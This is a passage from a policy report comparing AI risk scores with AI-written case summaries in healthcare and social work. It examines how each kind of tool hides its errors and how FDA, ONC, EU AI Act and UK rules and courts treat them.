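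The two kinds of tool also expose professionals to blame differently. If a social worker closes a case despite a high risk score and the child is later hurt, the score remains on file as a warning that the social worker ignored. A summary leaves no such evidence of disagreement, so it may feel safer to use. Haider and colleagues note that when AI contributes to a harmful decision, it is unclear whether the developer, the agency or the social worker is responsible. But a social worker who signs an AI-written note adopts its mistakes, so the personal risk is no smaller even if it is less obvious.

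Professionals are also more likely to discover a wrong prediction than an omission from a summary. If Mrs Doyle falls after receiving a low score, the nurse will probably remember the score, even though a patient with an 18% risk can fall without the prediction being wrong. If she falls after a summary left out her blood pressure, the nurse may never learn that the reading was in the file. Suppose each tool misleads a nurse in 10 out of 100 cases, and the nurse later discovers eight of the prediction errors but only two of the summary errors. The summarising tool will seem to make a quarter as many errors as the predictive tool, although both make the same number.

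The benefits of a summarising tool are also easier to see than those of a predictive one. One NHS social worker told Rothera and Macdonald that AI had cut the time spent on notes by 30% to 50%. A social worker with dyslexia found that it made eye contact easier during visits, and a child said the social worker had "really looked at me". Haider and colleagues report pilot findings from councils and Beam that Magic Notes cut the average time for a care assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30. Beam sells the tool, so its figures need independent confirmation, but social workers can notice for themselves when they get home earlier. When a risk score helps prevent a fall or an injury, nobody can tell that it would otherwise have happened.

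### Why a summary may deserve more suspicion

Some of these differences suggest that professionals misjudge which type of tool is riskier. A nurse who sees "18%" knows that it is an estimate and can disagree with it, but the same nurse may take a summary as the facts of the case and form an opinion from whatever it includes.

In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), healthcare professionals who work to reduce cardiac risk reviewed data that patients had recorded about themselves, with and without an AI summary. Many of them started with the summary and then checked particular charts, instead of looking through all the charts first. One said that after reading the summary, "my eyes would be more focused on confirming it". Their average workload score was lower with the summary (24.53) than without it (27.40), but the difference was not statistically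 significant.

This habit makes omissions even harder to find, because the reader looks mainly at the charts that the summary mentions. The participants knew that the summary was guiding them, and some liked it for that reason, but they couldn't know which other chart they would have stopped at without it.

Haider and colleagues question the idea that writing is clerical. Citing Rai and colleagues, they argue that writing is part of social work because social workers convey a family's situation through each word they choose. Practitioners who advised on their review worried that AI would miss "something not said" in a meeting. A social worker writing up a visit may remember that a child went quiet when a stepfather came in, and realise that it matters. They could miss this if they only corrected an AI draft that didn't mention the child's silence.

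The decisions that summaries influence may also get less scrutiny. One social worker told Wassall and colleagues that a tool for big decisions might solve "a problem that doesn't exist", because social workers already make those decisions with managers, the police and health services. The small everyday decisions were harder. Several people would check a misleading score about whether to open a child protection investigation, but no colleague would have reason to question it if a misleading summary led one social worker to put off a phone call until next week.

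This argument doesn't show that professionals should avoid summaries. A nurse with ten minutes to read a 600-page file will miss things with or without a summary, and a summary can include facts that no falls score uses, such as the stairs at home. A number can also influence people without their noticing, as it did one of the Allegheny screeners. Extra suspicion of a summary is most justified when a professional reads nothing else, and least justified when they already know the file and are using the summary to refresh their memory.

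Software that combines the two kinds of tool also makes it harder to trust one and distrust the other. In the Canadian study, the model summarised each note before giving its yes or no. A caseworker who saw only the answer wouldn't know that it depended on a summary, or what that summary had left out. *DistillNote* (2025) measured the effect of such a step by predicting heart failure from AI summaries instead of full notes. The summaries were 36% to 79% shorter, but the predictions were only 1.2% to 4.0% worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. This is a useful test for a tool that predicts heart failure, but a summary of Mrs Doyle's file could pass it without mentioning her stairs, because they have no bearing on heart failure.

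## What do the rules require these tools to show?

Few laws specify what a decision-support tool must display. Most classify tools by purpose and risk, and require the developers of the riskier ones to explain how the tool works, either to a regulator or to its users. A tool that uses a person's file to score their risk of falling can therefore come under different rules from one that summarizes the file.

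### When American software counts as a medical device

In the United States, software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may then have to review it before anyone can sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them:

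- The software doesn't analyse medical images or continuous signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and discharge summaries.
- It supports a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician doesn't rely mainly on them.

A ranked list of treatments counts as decision support, but a single specific diagnosis or instruction generally doesn't. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compare this year's FDA guidance with the 2022 version, which treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output and therefore as a device. FDA has deleted that statement, but it hasn't declared that risk scores qualify for the exemption. Instead, it says it won't enforce the device rules when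 only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This wording suits a recommended antibiotic better than a risk percentage, which isn't an option, but FDA's examples include several risk scores. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency can withdraw this leniency later.

One example is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a common blood test for heart strain. FDA doesn't intend to regulate it. If the same software also used genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction, FDA would regulate it, and it would do the same if the software predicted an event within the next 24 hours. Other pairs of examples follow a similar pattern:

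| FDA doesn't intend to regulate | FDA regulates |
|---|---|
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Risk of death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
| Care pathway for chronic low back pain | Care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Summary of a radiologist's written findings, with a suggested diagnosis | The same summary, if the software also analyses the scan |

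Urgency matters because FDA expects automation bias to be worse when a clinician has no time to consider other information. The guidance explicitly treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, which would cover TREWS and the Epic sepsis model. Software that detects deterioration from hourly pulse and oxygen readings is also a device, but CONCERN is harder to classify because it mostly uses patterns in nurses' charting.

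Mrs Doyle's falls score covers the next 30 days. FDA regulates scores that predict 24 hours ahead but not those that predict 90 days ahead, and Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear where the line is. A prediction's time horizon is also an imperfect guide to how urgent the decision is. Mrs Doyle might not fall for three weeks, but her nurse still has only ten minutes to decide on precautions.

### What the clinician must be able to review

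FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, users and patients, the inputs it needs, and how they built and tested it. These global explanations should be in plain language and detailed enough for clinicians to judge whether the test patients resembled their own. The output should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and any missing or unexpected data.

The guidance gives the example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The follow-up decision isn't urgent, and the developer clearly states who should use the software. But clinicians can't see which parts of the patient's record it uses, how varied the training and test patients were, or which variables most influenced its recommendations, so FDA would regulate it as a device.

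By the same reasoning, a falls score shown alone would probably be a device, while the same score shown with its main factors and good documentation might not be. So output specificity and factor visibility both affect a tool's legal status. The documentation wouldn't have to include SHAP values, and the model wouldn't have to be simple enough to read. If Mrs Doyle's blood pressure readings were missing, the display should show that they are missing. It wouldn't have to mention her broken glasses, because eyesight isn't one of the model's inputs.

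The 2026 version adds that developers should avoid information overload by putting the most relevant information first. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to help companies with complex or proprietary models, which can now disclose less detail. FDA assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation won't rely mainly on it. But in experiments with planted errors, explanations did not reliably stop clinicians from following wrong advice.

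A developer also first judges for itself whether its software meets the conditions. If it decides the software does, it can sell it without FDA having checked the explanation or the accuracy figures. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA has often been too cautious about low-risk software, but they still warn that risk scores could endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

### Where summaries fit

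FDA's list of functions that support a clinician's judgement includes "patient data reports and summaries" such as discharge papers. In one modest example, a program gathers possible aftercare instructions, medicines and follow-up appointments for a clinician preparing discharge papers. But the radiology example shows that a summary can even suggest a diagnosis and remain unregulated, provided that a clinician reviews, revises and finalises it.

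Summaries must also meet the other conditions, including independent review, but that condition concerns the basis for a recommendation, and many summaries don't recommend anything. The reassuring summary of Mrs Doyle's six notes left out the burnt saucepan, but it gave no advice whose basis a clinician could ask to see. FDA wants recommendations to be based on inputs that don't omit material information, but it sets no similar standard for what a summary leaves out.

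The device rules cover only medical purposes. FDA counts licensed clinical social workers as health care professionals, so software that helps them treat depression could come under the guidance. The Allegheny score doesn't, because it predicts removal from home, which isn't a disease.

### The end of the source-attribute rule

A separate American rule deals more directly with what users can see. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. Hospitals need certified systems to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments, so ONC's requirements affect almost every hospital.

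Since January 2025, ONC has required certified record systems to let users see "source attributes", a set of facts about how each decision-support tool works. A predictive tool supplied by the system's developer has 31, covering its purpose, inputs, known limits, fairness checks, test results and schedule for updates. Tools based on written clinical rules have only 13. ONC defines a predictive tool more broadly than this report does, as one that learns from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Some summarising tools could fit that definition.

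Source attributes are global explanations, like the one-page sheet Duke gave staff about Sepsis Watch. A nurse could learn from them, for example, that the developers tested a falls score only on patients under 80.

HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) proposed removing these requirements in December 2025. The American Hospital Association asked the government to keep them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026), but ONC published a final rule on 28 October 2026 that removes them. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the change takes effect on 28 December, so the requirements are still in force. The final rule also no longer requires developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC abandoned many of the other cuts it had proposed.

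ONC bases its reasoning partly on developers' reports that most clinicians didn't engage with the information. Those reports are believable, since a nurse with ten minutes won't spend them reading about validation studies. But a hospital committee could use the same information to reject a poor tool before any nurse saw it, so one careful reading might protect thousands of patients.

Hospitals can still ask for the information when they buy software. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that contracts will replace many of the old requirements and advises hospitals to review their contracts. A large hospital group may have the lawyers and bargaining power to insist on test results, while a small rural hospital may have to accept what the developer offers. FDA's recommendations cover much of the same information,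 but only for software with a medical purpose. A developer may follow them just to stay outside the device rules.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because of its use, and the listed uses include deciding who qualifies for essential public services, prioritising emergency patients and helping to examine asylum claims. The list doesn't name child protection, so a score like Allegheny's would have to fit another category.

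For high-risk systems, the Act creates three kinds of duty that affect what people see:

| Duty | Who benefits | What they should get |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The organisation using the system | Instructions covering accuracy, limits, known risks and how to interpret the output |
| Human oversight | The staff using it | The means to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output |
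| Explanation | A person significantly affected by a decision | A clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

None of these rules clearly requires a list of factors beside each prediction. The instructions must cover a system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", and well-trained staff could in principle interpret a score alone. The right to an explanation applies to the listed uses, not to medical devices, and it belongs to the person affected. If a council in an EU country refused Mrs Doyle home care on the basis of such a system, she could ask what part it had played. Her social worker has no equivalent right, but would find it hard to answer her without that information.

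These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The exemption for preparatory work

Some tools with a listed use can avoid high-risk status if they pose no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the decision, and fit at least one of four descriptions. Two of these could cover summarising tools. One is performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories. The other is doing preparatory work for an assessment that a person will make, and the Act's introductory text gives indexing, searching, translation and the processing of text or speech as examples.

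A tool that profiles people can never use this exemption. Profiling means using software to evaluate aspects of a person from their data, for example to predict their health or behaviour. A falls score does this, so if an EU council used one to decide who qualified for home care, the score would be high-risk even if it played only a small part in the decision.

A tool that summarises case notes seems to influence the social worker's decision materially, although its developer could argue that condensing six notes only prepares the assessment. Of the two accurate summaries of Mrs Doyle's notes, one could lead a social worker to close the case and the other to arrange visits. The same question would arise if an EU country adopted a summariser of asylum interviews like the Home Office's.

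Summarising can also turn into profiling. Language models easily slip from reporting an event ("she slipped in the bathroom on the night of 10 March") to evaluating the person ("she is becoming unsafe at home"), sometimes within a sentence, so the same tool could produce both exempt summaries and profiles. A developer that claims the exemption has to document its reasons, and regulators can ask to see them. Those reasons would be more convincing if the developer had tested how often the summaries contained judgements that weren't in the notes.

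### Transparency records and guidance in Britain

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. A record names the team responsible and describes the tool's purpose, data, risks and place in the decision. The requirement comes from government policy rather than an Act of Parliament. Councils can publish records but don't have to.

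These records are global explanations written for the public. They can help a journalist find out that a department uses a tool, or a campaigner ask why it uses certain data.

Departments can also withhold sensitive details. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine learning model to choose which benefit claims its staff should review. The department says some criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. Allegheny County hid its factors for a similar reason, though it was worried about its own staff rather than claimants. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab object that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so most people reviewed were paid correctly and may never learn why the department chose them.

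Social care in England has guidance but no binding rules on what AI tools must show. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published jointly with the health department on 20 November, is "non-statutory" and mainly for local authorities. It comes with a quick guide for practitioners, and the departments say they expect to add to it.

Ministers presented the guidance mainly as a way to reduce paperwork. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) says that the guidance sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. It mentions uses such as summarising case notes, searching case histories and identifying gaps in support, but not risk scores. It reports that an AI tool in Swindon cut the time social workers needed to write up an assessment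 from 4 hours to 1.5. It gives no figure for how accurate or complete those assessments were, which a social worker would need to decide how much of the saved time to spend on checking.

In the same announcement, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children and families, says organisations must take responsibility for governing AI and supporting its use. Her statement is a useful response to councils that leave all the risk with the social worker who signs the note, but councils don't have to follow the guidance.

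Predictive tools already had separate guidance. In April 2024 the Department for Education published advice for councils that develop or use data analytics in children's services. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Guidance for local authorities on data analytics in children's social care* (2024), written at the department's request, says that both managers and developers need to make sure councils use data ethically.

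### What the courts expect

English courts may do more than this guidance to make social workers check AI text. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) describes a Family Court case in which Cornwall Council wanted to take three children into care. An independent social worker had used Microsoft Copilot to generate an entire report from her notes. She said the conclusions were her own, but two of her reports still contained Copilot's comments on the drafting, including a comment that one version was more likely to withstand cross-examination.

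The court did not give significant weight to her evidence, partly because of the AI and partly because the evidence lacked rigour and clarity. It accepted low-risk uses such as transcription and spelling, but thought generating a whole report from notes might amount to letting AI write the evidence. The distinction resembles the EU's exemption for preparatory work and is just as hard to apply to a summary, which is more than a transcript but less than a full report.

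In another case this year, *Abbott v MOD*, the High Court gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool because nobody could examine how the tool had reached its results. The court didn't analyse the point in detail, but a council that relied on an unexplained risk score in court could face the same objection.

### Do predictions carry heavier duties than summaries?

Predictive tools generally face stricter requirements than summarising tools, though not because their outputs are more precise. An estimate of a patient's risk of dying within 90 days of a transplant is very specific, yet FDA does not apply its device requirements to it. American device rules are stricter when a prediction is urgent, uses unfamiliar data or directs the clinician, and the AI Act is stricter when software profiles people. Predictive tools often meet at least one of these conditions, while developers can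 more easily present a summarising tool as support or preparation. ONC's rule has also required more information about predictive tools than about tools based on written rules, but it will soon stop requiring information about either.

There are good reasons to treat predictions and summaries differently. A risk score bears directly on a decision, and one badly weighted factor can distort thousands of scores in the same direction. Regulators can also enforce accuracy standards more easily for predictions, because there is no agreed standard for what a complete summary contains. If every program that shortened a letter needed a regulator's approval, professionals would wait longer for time-saving tools, including many whose mistakes would do little harm.

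The main argument against the difference is that it depends on summaries being neutral accounts of the record, and Gemma's summaries of men's and women's files were not. The difficulty of measuring a summary's errors is also a reason to require testing.

Lighter rules for summaries could also encourage developers to make their tools vaguer. Suppose a company removes "18% chance of a fall within 30 days" from its display and has a language model write "recent notes suggest growing concern about her balance" instead. The sentence may worry the nurse just as much, but nobody can later check whether it was accurate. The change wouldn't necessarily qualify the tool for the lighter rules, because the FDA looks at what software is for and the AI Act's definition of profiling doesn't require a number. But a regulator would have to read many summaries to notice the problem, whereas a percentage is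 easy to spot.

Rules for summaries could differ from those for predictions. A regulator could require each summary to list the documents the tool had read and those it had not, so a doctor could see, for example, that the nurses' notes were missing. It could also require developers to publish how often their tools left out important facts in tests, and whether the summaries changed when testers swapped a person's gender, as Rickman did. A council could ask for these test results before signing a contract, without waiting for a new law.
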